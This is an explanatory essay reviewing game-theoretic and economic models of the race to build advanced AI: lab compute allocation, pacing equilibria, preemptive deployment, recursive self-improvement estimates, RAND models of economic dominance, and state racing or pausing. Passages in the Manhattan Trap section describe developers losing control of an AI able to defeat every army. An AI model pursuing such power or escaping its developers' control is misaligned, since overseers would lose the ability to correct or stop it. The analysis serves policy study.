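In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race. It sets no limit on research, so a lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

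The audits could still make development safer. If they led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54% in the model. But the labs would also race faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75% and leaving nothing for customers. They can do this because the model gives them no income from customers during the takeoff. Real companies need that income, so they would probably speed up less.

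A voluntary promise to slow down would not solve the problem in this model either. If one lab cut its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. If all the labs promised to slow down together, each would want to break the promise, because at the slow pace another month of delay is worth far less than the 8.3% it requires.

Publishing all research immediately would work much better. Each lab's research would advance all of them equally, so no lab could get ahead, and the labs would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Gan acknowledges that real open-source releases are delayed, leave some research private and help foreign rivals.

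The prediction about the accord is testable in principle. It would be wrong if the companies that signed it cut the share of compute they use for capability research and kept it low, with no new law, major accident or chip shortage to explain the change. Slower progress alone would not refute it, because the research might have become harder.

Testing this prediction would require figures for each company's use of compute before and after the signing, and the accord doesn't require the companies to publish even their audit results. Unchanged research shares would only weakly support Gan's model, because many other theories would also predict that a voluntary agreement with no speed limit won't reduce speed.

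### When firms can respond to each other

In Gan's model, promises fail partly because a lab sets its research share once and never reacts to what its rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, lets two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. It finds that they can sometimes restrain themselves without a government.

A safety threshold represents the state of safety research. It rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm advances when racing at top speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold, and it remains during a pause until the threshold catches up.

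A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. For example, suppose racing adds 20% a year to a firm's profits and takes 10% a year from its rival's, while safety rises at half of top speed. Suppose also the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

If a firm slows to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing, it gives up 10 percentage points of growth a year. If the rival slows too, the firm gets 5 points back, so slowing together costs each firm only 5 points. In return, they avoid the hazard. There are three possibilities:

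- Hazard below 5% a year: the firms race. Even slowing together isn't worth it.
- Hazard between 5% and 10%: both racing and pacing are equilibria. Slowing together is worthwhile, but slowing alone is not.
- Hazard above 10%: pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival never does.

Fudenberg and Koh prove a more general version of this result, in which the hazard can rise with distance from the threshold. At intermediate levels of hazard, the theory doesn't predict which outcome the firms will reach, as with the two coffee shops described earlier.

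The firms can sustain pacing in this middle range by threatening to race. Both keep to the speed of safety, and if either speeds up, both race from then on. Each firm only has to believe that the other will notice and respond, so pacing requires neither generosity nor a contract.

Pacing is also easier to start early. If capabilities are only slightly above the threshold, firms that are level with each other pause and wait for safety to catch up. But if safety has fallen far behind, waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger, so the same firms race, even though they would have paced if the gap had been smaller.

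This is a more hopeful picture than Gan's, but it depends on a clear safety threshold that both firms can see. Developers disagree about how safe their systems are. A firm could speed up and claim that it was still below the threshold, and its rival would have to decide whether to believe it.

### What secrecy does to restraint

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that a rival sees a new capability only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build up a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if both race afterwards.

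The effect can be large in the middle range. With the numbers in the example and a discount rate of 25% a year, the formula implies that a 6% hazard can sustain pacing only if the delay is less than about 13 months, while an 8% hazard can sustain it with a delay of a little over four years. These figures depend on invented growth rates. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, the permitted delays would be a tenth as long.

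Secrecy makes no difference when the hazard is below the lower limit, where pacing fails even if firms see everything quickly, or above the upper limit, where pacing can survive any delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could help by revealing progress before a product is released. The accord's external audits might slow development in this way, despite Gan's prediction. But rivals have to learn what the auditor finds, so an auditor that reports only to the company's own board doesn't shorten the delay.

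### Why deploy a system that is probably harmful?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) offers an explanation for why some people keep building advanced AI even though they say it could kill everyone. It models the end of the race, when each of two players decides whether to deploy AGI before the other does.

The player that deploys first pays a cost and, if the system is safe, wins the prize. If the system isn't safe, both players suffer the same catastrophe. A player that lets its rival go first avoids that cost but faces the same risk of catastrophe.

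For example, suppose deployment costs 10, the prize is worth 100, second place is worth nothing, and the system has a 50% chance of being safe. The table shows each player's expected payoff for two sizes of catastrophe.

| | Catastrophe costs each player 200 | Catastrophe costs each player 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −60 | −160 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −100 | −200 |

Deploying first has a very low payoff in both columns, but it is still 40 higher than the payoff from letting the rival deploy first. Making the catastrophe worse lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the decision. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

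If the second player gets nothing, going first is better than going second whenever:

prize > cost of deployment ÷ probability of safety

But deployment is worthwhile in its own right only if:

prize > (cost of deployment + probability of catastrophe × loss) ÷ probability of safety

In the first column, these thresholds are 20 and 220. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", in which a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to 400, the upper threshold rises to 420, widening the region. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies the same argument to Washington and Beijing, claiming that each fears the other's success more than the technology's danger.

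The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the rival is about to deploy. A player that trusted its rival to wait would expect −60 from deploying and zero from waiting, so it would wait too. Restraint becomes stable for a similar reason in the RAND game described earlier when the shared loss is large enough. Tan answers that the RAND game describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in this model the race has already started and each player expects the other to continue.

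Trust would also be hard to maintain if the prize were growing. Once it exceeded 220, deployment would be profitable even if the rival was willing to wait, so each player would want to act just before that point, and just before its rival. This makes Tan's assumption more reasonable, but the paper doesn't derive it, since its thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment.

The cancellation is exact only if both players' systems are equally likely to be safe. The danger gives a player another reason to go first if it thinks its own system is safer, but can make it hold back if it thinks its rival's is. Suppose a player gives its own system a 40% chance of being safe and its rival's a 50% chance. If a catastrophe has a payoff of −400, the player expects −210 from deploying and −200 from letting the rival go first, so it waits.

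Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable AI disaster, won't slow the race by itself. It may convince people that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, but that cancels out. To slow the race, it would have to lead to new rules that change the payoffs, such as penalties for unsafe deployment or an agreement to share the prize. In the first column of the table, neither player would wait as long as is best for both unless the second player got about 48% of the prize. The prediction about warning shots would be wrong if developers slowed down after a disaster without any such change.

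Tan supports the model by noting that AI development accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. This fits the suicide region, but it also fits the simpler explanation that developers expected to gain. A company that puts the risk at 10% and the benefits very high may still think deployment is a good bet. Placing a company in the suicide region would require evidence that it expected to lose overall and went ahead only because of its rivals.

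### What a faster takeoff does to the race

The three models mostly imply that a faster takeoff makes racing more attractive, but for different reasons.

Only Gan's model sets the length of takeoff directly. With the contest sensitivity held at 0.075, labs use 33% of their compute for capability research in a 36-month takeoff, 50% in an 18-month takeoff and 95% in a 12-month takeoff. They race harder in a short takeoff because a month of delay reduces the hazard less. The probability of catastrophe rises less sharply, from 66% in the 36-month case to 79% in the 12-month case.

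*Cooperating against Catastrophe* has no setting for takeoff speed, and the closest equivalent is the firms' top speed relative to the speed of safety research. If their top speed doubles in the earlier example and safety research doesn't accelerate, the limits of the middle range rise from 5% and 10% to 15% and 30%. A hazard of 12% a year, previously too high for mutual racing to be an equilibrium, is then too low for pacing to be one. Faster development also means that a rival can gain a larger lead during a fixed delay in seeing its progress. But if AI accelerates safety research as much as capability research, this argument for racing becomes much weaker.

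In Tan's model, a fast takeoff could make going first more or less attractive, because neither threshold includes the growth rate of AI. It might leave the second player with less, which would make going first more attractive. It might also leave less time for safety research. If the chance of a safe system in the first column of the table falls from 50% to 25%, the advantage of going first shrinks from 40 to 15 because the winner is less likely to get a usable prize, but deployment also becomes much more dangerous.

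Gan's calculation probably understates the effect of a fast takeoff, because it assumes that a month's head start is worth the same however fast AI is improving. If a month's lead makes the leader's system much more capable than its rivals' systems, κ should be higher. Doubling κ in the 18-month case is enough to make labs use 95% of their compute for research. How much κ should rise depends on whether the leader's advantage grows during the takeoff or the followers catch up.

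## Whether a lead grows until one developer dominates

Whether a leader pulls away during a takeoff depends partly on whether progress keeps accelerating once AI does the research.

### When AI research speeds itself up

Let E be all the research effort that has ever gone into AI software, and S the level the software has reached. Software means everything that improves AI without extra chips, such as better training methods. The simplest model is:

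S = E^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort quadruples the software level. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple to double the software level.

Now suppose AI takes over all of the research and the number of chips stays the same. Better software means more or better AI researchers, so effort accumulates at a pace proportional to S. Say that going from 100 units of effort to 200 takes a year. The next doubling, from 200 to 400, requires twice as much work, but the researchers doing it are 2^r times as productive. Each doubling of effort therefore takes this many times as long as the one before:

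2 ÷ 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and growth accelerates. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long, and growth slows. If r is 1, every doubling takes a year.

Even small differences from 1 compound with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months when r is 1.2 and about three and a half years when r is 0.8.

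Human population growth once accelerated, according to *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a note from the research group Forethought. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, and 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people could farm more land, and they also came up with better ways to farm it.

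If r stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good in a finite time, which is impossible. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months, and even an infinite number of doublings would take less than eight years in total. Davidson and his co-authors expect r to drop below 1 eventually, as AI approaches physical limits, so progress would follow an S-shaped curve, speeding up and then slowing down. How far software improves before r drops below 1 matters a great deal for a race.

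### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate r, researchers divide the number of times a field's software has doubled in efficiency by the number of times cumulative effort has doubled. Davidson and colleagues collect several such estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem), about 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for general problem solvers. Good data are scarce, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes frequent measurements of progress as the exception in software research.

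These figures all measure efficiency, which means getting the same result from less computing. Better software also lets AI do new things, which raises r, while a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers it. After adjusting for both, Davidson and Houlden estimate r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last if r is 0.4, and one-sixth as long if r is 3.6.

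The adjustments involve a lot of judgement. One commenter on Davidson and Houlden's paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, objected that half the inputs to one of its key estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. That worry seems fair, and the width of the range is probably more informative than its centre.

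Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly 50% chance that software research alone could sustain accelerating progress. The estimate leaves out regulation and other human obstacles, so their overall probability would be lower.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are more sceptical of such estimates. They first used the number of published papers as a measure of effort, and got central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But counting papers misses ideas that cross from one field to another. Language models, for example, depend on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision.

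Their other method used OpenAI's spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language-model training about threefold. Ho and Whitfill give computing about two thirds of the weight among the inputs. If staff get the remaining third, r is about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold.

The estimates of r describe what happens when staff and computing grow together, so a figure near 1 does not mean that an explosion is as likely as not. If AI replaces the staff while the stock of chips stays fixed, only labour grows. Labour has a weight of one third, so doubling it alone raises research input by just 26%. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of r by three, which puts all of them below 1. If no amount of thought can replace experiments, even a very high r would not produce an explosion.

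Applying the same division to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 would count the shortage twice, since their figure already allows for it. The two groups mostly disagree about how severe the shortage would be, and so about whether a million AI researchers could make rapid progress by thinking harder about small experiments or would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, and testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

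They have two further doubts about the model. It sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, although some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time to run. It also treats progress as a growing number of AI researchers, when most people imagine each one getting smarter. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a brilliant one is worth, so it's unclear whether correcting this would raise or lower r.

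AI could also speed up the supply of chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that r for chip design is perhaps 4 after allowing for the easiest improvements running out, and comfortably above 1 after also allowing for the approach of fundamental limits. They are even more confident that r is above 1 for building chips with robots. They give the chip design loop a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, and the chip production loop an 80% chance. When several loops run at once, their r values add up, so software at 0.6 and chip design at 0.6 would together exceed the threshold of 1. They put the chance of sustained acceleration at 75% for software and chip design combined, and at 90% when chip production is included.

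One developer's chance of dominating depends partly on whether the feedback loop driving progress runs mainly through software or chips. A developer can improve its own software in secret, but better chips involve companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which can also sell to its rivals.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI and working faster as a result. The data are Anthropic's own, and a speed-up alone doesn't show whether the process can sustain itself.

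In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to measure whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating if human labour, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. This happens if a 1% higher level of software raises the pace of improvement by more than 1%.

Two effects add up to that percentage. Past progress may make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and better software lets AI contribute more research. In the simple model above, with r at 0.8, a 1% improvement in software makes discovery 0.25% slower by using up easy ideas and 1% faster by improving the AI researchers. The total is 0.75%, so growth fades. With r at 1.2, the effects are +0.17% and +1%, which total 1.17%, so growth accelerates.

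In the simple model, AI does all the research, so 1% better software speeds up research by 1%. People still do some of the research today, so the real speedup could be much smaller. It also depends on two effects multiplied together. If 1% better software makes AI only 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.6%, the speedup is 0.3%.

Cunningham and colleagues then put rough numbers on this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single score. For acceleration to sustain itself, each point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much faster AI engineers reportedly work, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code by themselves.

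Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity and 15% to a fourfold gain, so the estimate is well short of the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues also find that the return has been rising. Even below the threshold, AI progress can speed up because companies are still adding chips and staff.

The estimate deserves a lot of caution. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026), a note by two of the same authors for an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, described the calibration as a very loose first draft and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Reported productivity is also a weak measure, because an engineer who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments.

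Developers could narrow the uncertainty by publishing more. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their laboratories, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Public figures cover only part of this. Better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, 700-fold in seven years. This means efficiency doubled about every nine months, but it doesn't show how much of the recent progress is due to AI.

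### How a constant lag becomes a wider gap

Calendar lag is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are on a given date. People often treat the two as the same, and in a steady race they nearly are.

Suppose a follower passes through the same stages as the leader, always six months later. In each row of this table, the leader's first doubling of effort takes a year. Each number is the ratio of the leader's software level to the follower's.

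| Returns to research | After 1 year | After 4 years | After 6 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 23 |

The follower in the bottom row stays six months behind the leader. But six months brings far more progress at the end, so the leader's software goes from 1.5 times as good as the follower's after one year to 23 times as good after seven. The 23-fold figure is sensitive to the assumption that r stays at 1.2 as growth becomes extremely fast, and a modest fall in r would shrink it.

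When AI progress accelerates, a constant time lag between developers produces a growing capability gap. If rivals can copy any advance within six months, they stay at most six months behind, but they would have to copy faster and faster to stop the gap from widening. This weakens the common argument that no developer will dominate because ideas spread and rivals always catch up.

Followers might catch up. AI could help them imitate as well as help leaders invent, and copying is usually easier once someone has shown that a thing is possible. In the bottom row of the table, the follower learns nothing from the leader.

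### From a lead to dominance

Even a 23-fold lead in software is not enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The leader also has to keep its methods secret, stay ahead of imitators and turn better software into power over other people.

A developer that keeps its best model for its own research avoids showing rivals what is possible, but gives up sales income that could buy chips. Ho and Whitfill suggest that companies might concentrate on automating AI research during a software explosion, so progress could accelerate before most of the world knew about it. This strategy is most plausible if the company already has all the chips it needs. If a shortage of chips is holding back its research, it will want customers or a rich backer.

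A rival can also imitate the leader all at once by stealing its finished model. This would close a software gap that took years of research to build, although the rival would need enough computers to run the model and benefit from it. A rival that couldn't copy the leader might attack it instead, which the next section covers.

Turning software into power may be the hardest step. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI research, from "broad" ones that matter across the economy. AI could become extremely good at narrow tasks without improving as quickly at broad ones. A developer would then have the best AI researchers in the world without being any better at building factories or weapons. To dominate, a private company would probably also need its own government to at least tolerate it.

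People differ on how much power counts as dominance. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* contrasts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, an edge large enough for complete world domination, with the "robust military superiority" that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written about. A state could have clear military superiority and still be unable to dominate a nuclear-armed rival.

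### RAND's model of economic dominance

One way a lead might turn into power is through economic growth. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from RAND, models a leader and a follower, each of which may be a country or a bloc of countries, and tracks three gaps between them:

- **Technology:** how much better the leader's AI is.
- **Deployment:** how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI.
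- **Hardware:** how much more computing capacity the leader has for running AI.

A lead can grow because better AI is easier to deploy, and deployment produces experience and data that improve the AI further. Deployment also brings in income to buy hardware, which allows more deployment. But followers imitate and invest, so gaps tend to close.

If hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has faded, the technology gap (x) and the deployment gap (z) change at these rates:

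change in x = λₓx + βz

change in z = ρx + λ_z z

β is how much deployment improves technology, and ρ is how much better technology increases deployment. The λ terms are each gap's own tendency to shrink or grow. A λₓ of −0.14, for example, would halve the technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λₓ means that the leader's better AI widens its own lead, as in an intelligence explosion.

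Both gaps close only if two conditions hold:

λₓ + λ_z < 0

λₓ × λ_z > β × ρ

Suppose both λ terms are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is smaller, and the gaps close. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is larger, and the gaps grow without limit. So in this model a lead can become permanent even if AI does not improve itself and followers steadily copy technology. This happens when deployment and technology reinforce each other faster than imitation erodes the lead, which Sytsma calls a development flywheel.

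Scarce hardware changes the calculation. The leader can then deploy AI only as widely as its chips allow, which usually slows it down. But the shortage can also protect the leader if it spends its extra income on chips. When investment responds quickly to productivity, a small gap grows if:

β × μ > λₓ × (λ_h + μ)

Here μ is how strongly extra income increases hardware investment, and λ_h is the hardware gap's own tendency to close. If λₓ and λ_h are both −0.2 and μ is 0.05, the gap grows only if β is above 0.6. Doubling μ to 0.1 lowers that threshold to 0.2. A country that invests more of its extra income in data centres could therefore keep its lead even if it learns much less from deployment.

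Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader gets a head start lasting 3 to 24 months, after which its initial advantages fade. Sytsma counts a run as a "decisive economic advantage" if feedback makes the gaps grow, and separately counts runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's. A gap that large would require the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for two decades.

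| Head start and speed of investment | Gaps close | Gaps grow, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months, fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months, slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months, fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start hardly changes whether the gaps grow, but it makes a 100-fold gap more likely within 20 years. Slow investment mostly makes the gaps grow later.

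### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

About half of the 4,000 runs reached a 100-fold income gap, but this is limited evidence for eventual dominance because most of it comes from one assumption. Sytsma draws λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about 62% of runs. A positive λₓ makes the gaps grow regardless of the values the other parameters take within their ranges.

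Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λₓ. Another 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel. About 1,500 runs should have had a negative λₓ, so roughly 5% of those ended with a 100-fold gap. For someone who doubts that AI will make a technology lead self-reinforcing, that 5% is a better guide than the headline figure of one half.

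If neither side learns from the other, λₓ is positive when r is above 1 and negative when r is below 1. In the earlier example, with r at 1.2 and a six-month lag, the technology gap, measured in logarithms as in Sytsma's model, widens at a rate of 14% a year after one year (λₓ = 0.14), 25% after four years (0.25) and 51% after six (0.51). Sytsma's upper limit of 0.50 is therefore not outlandish for an intelligence explosion. The even draw of λₓ is harder to defend, because it makes a self-widening lead more likely than not before the simulation begins. Imitation would reduce λₓ, and could make it negative even if r were above 1.

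Sytsma gets the upper limit by assuming that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap. The half has some empirical support, but the quarter is a simplifying assumption. If only a tenth remained, the same formula would give an upper limit of about 0.21. The calculation produces a speed at which the gap would widen, but the model applies that speed to each unit of the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

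Sytsma counts some very mild outcomes as "decisive". In the runs where the gaps grew but income stayed below the 100-fold mark, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years. Sytsma includes these runs because their gaps would keep growing, but 20 years is a long time for an economy's parameters to stay fixed. The model's follower also doesn't try harder to catch up as it falls further behind. If it did, the gap might become very large but would eventually stop growing.

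Sytsma also leaves out alliances and assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it. The report shows how a technological lead could become an enormous economic one under certain assumptions, but it states explicitly that economic dominance does not imply the power to coerce other countries.

Sytsma's simulations suggest that an economic lead built on chips and customers is much easier to interrupt than one built on self-improving software, even if the exact percentages are unreliable. One simulated policy restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its technology once its income reaches five times the follower's. At medium strength, this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the runs without a self-reinforcing technology lead, but in only 6% of the runs with one. Limiting where the leader could deploy its AI prevented the gap in only 15%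 and under 1% of those runs, respectively.

### What a measured gap can show

The simplest way to measure a gap between developers is to time how long the follower takes to match the score of the leader's best released model. This gives the lag between public models, which can differ a lot from the lag between the models inside the companies. Suppose the leader uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it. Three months after that release, the follower releases an equally good model that it had finished two months before. The public lag is three months, but the real lag is seven. Secret research during a takeoff would make the public lag an even less reliable measure.

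The lag between closed models and open ones, which anyone can download, measures how soon a capability becomes widely available. It can overstate the gap between leading developers, because two companies that both keep their best models closed may be much closer to each other than either is to the best open model. The gap between countries can differ from both, depending on which companies each country has.

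A follower can also be close to the leader in model quality but far behind in other ways. In an essay about the RAND report, Sytsma gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. More efficient training can help a follower build a comparable model, but it doesn't give the follower as many data centres or as many businesses using AI. Rankings of AI models measure only model quality, the first of the three gaps in the RAND model.

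Frequent changes of leader would show that no developer has pulled away so far, but they wouldn't refute a prediction that one will pull away later, during a takeoff. In the earlier table, the follower's disadvantage after a year is almost the same whether r is 0.8 or 1.2, and the rows diverge only later.

Tracking the lag and the pace of progress together would give better evidence. If AI progress becomes three times as fast and a six-month lag stays at six months, the follower is three times as many doublings behind as before. To keep the capability gap the same, it has to cut its lag to two months. If followers kept doing this through a sustained acceleration, that would be strong evidence against the idea that a fast takeoff leaves one developer far ahead.

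## Games between states: racing, pausing and sabotage

A state that fears a rival will pull far ahead can race, negotiate a pause or try to sabotage the rival's project. Which of these makes sense depends on how the state values the possible outcomes. In this table, each state either restrains its AI development or races, and State 1's payoff comes first.

| | State 2: restrains | State 2: races |
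|---|---|---|
| State 1: restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State 1: races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and get 2.

Now suppose that a state racing alone might lose control of its AI, which reduces the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. If its rival shows restraint, a state now gets 3 by also showing restraint and only 2.5 by racing, so neither state has a reason to break a mutual pause. But if its rival races, a state still gets 2 by racing and 1 by showing restraint. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. This is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show restraint too. With these numbers, a state prefers restraint if it thinks the probability that its rival will show restraint is more than two-thirds.

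Changing one payoff makes the race avoidable, so people can agree on the game theory and still disagree about whether states must race for AI. They disagree about the payoffs, which depend on how dangerous AI is, how much the winner gains and what governments want.

### Where the payoffs come from

In the RAND game, Abraham and colleagues show that mutual restraint is an equilibrium when:

shared harm > (0.5 − x) × (first prize − second prize)

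Here x is the chance that a country keeping to the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. In the earlier example, the threshold was 20.

The report also models a race with many rounds, each with the same chance that AGI arrives. Until it does, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose these returns are the numbers in the table above, and both countries show restraint until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The country that accelerates first is more likely to win if AGI arrives immediately, but otherwise it faces the lower returns of mutual racing. According to the report's formula, if the chance of AGI in each round is below 50%, the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint between countries that would race if they chose only once.

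The threat of retaliation is weaker when AGI is close, because the race may end before retaliation takes effect. Retaliation also requires each country to notice when the other cheats. If both countries knew which round would be the last, they would race from the start. Neither could punish cheating in the last round, so both would race then. That would remove the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

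*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, begins with a model of the United States and China in which cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" that upset the military balance and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation could become worthwhile when Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals. In both RAND papers, enough shared danger can support restraint, but they differ on whether repeating the game helps.

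Roussel and colleagues model a catastrophe that can be much worse than losing the race. A safe win is worth 1, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on expert surveys. A simplified example with invented odds shows how a catastrophe's severity changes the outcome. Suppose two states are level, a state racing alone wins 90% of the time, and second place is worth nothing. A catastrophe happens only if the winner raced.

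- If a catastrophe costs each state less than about 2, both race.
- If it costs between 2 and 22, they face a trust dilemma.
- If it costs more than 22, each pauses even if the other races.

The last threshold is so high because a state that pauses alone lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%, since its rival will probably win anyway. Raising the payoff for second place has a larger effect on the first threshold. If that payoff is 0.3, a mutual pause becomes stable once the loss from a catastrophe reaches about 1.1.

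Roussel and colleagues also find that when one state is ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races. The leader expects to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake. A race is most likely when the states are nearly level. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive.

They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite open letters from scientists and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. These letters and polls are weak evidence about the payoffs in the model, which are those of governments, because a government could share the public's fear and still worry more about its rival.

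### The Manhattan Trap

Advocates of a US race to superintelligence usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make such a race self-defeating.

One danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, a rival would see a US project to build it as a threat to its existence. The rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this risk if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, which would be very hard at the necessary scale. Its rivals might also hold back because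 they thought they could win, but that implies a close race with no spare time for safety.

A race also makes loss of control more likely. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, because rivals could keep up if AI improved gradually. Such speed leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system. An AI that could defeat every army would be extremely dangerous to its own developers if they lost control of it.

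Even a controlled superintelligence could threaten democracy at home. The few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of their country as over foreign states, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should show restraint if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. The threshold in the opening example was 67%, and the difference comes entirely from the payoffs Katzke and Futerman chose.

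The three dangers are good reasons to think that both states would be better off if neither raced, but this is true in a prisoner's dilemma as well as a trust dilemma. The game is a trust dilemma only if each state also prefers mutual restraint to racing while the other holds back, which does not follow from racing being dangerous.

In the paper's example of this problem, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, it will build superintelligence despite the danger.

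The best objection to this example is that it leaves out any agreement between the two states. If inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to below 10%, the United States would do better to hold back. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and be separate from the wider economy. Under their assumptions, a state wants security rather than conquest, and a reliable pause provides security without the dangers of a race.

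This reply works for states that want only security. Suppose a secure stalemate is worth 1, and being dominated or losing control is worth 0. A state with a 90% chance of winning safely would still break a pause if it valued dominance at least slightly more than 11% above security. If the combined dangers cut its chance of success to 50%, it would have to value dominance more than twice as much as security. The argument is therefore strongest for people who believe that the dangers are large and that governments are not trying to dominate each other. It doesn't show that a state should hold back when it expects its rival to race.

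Some scholars reject the premise of a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to make any lead temporary. If they are right, states have less to gain by racing and less reason to attack a leader. A state that wrongly feared a first strike could still be quick to start a war.

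### Deterrence by sabotage

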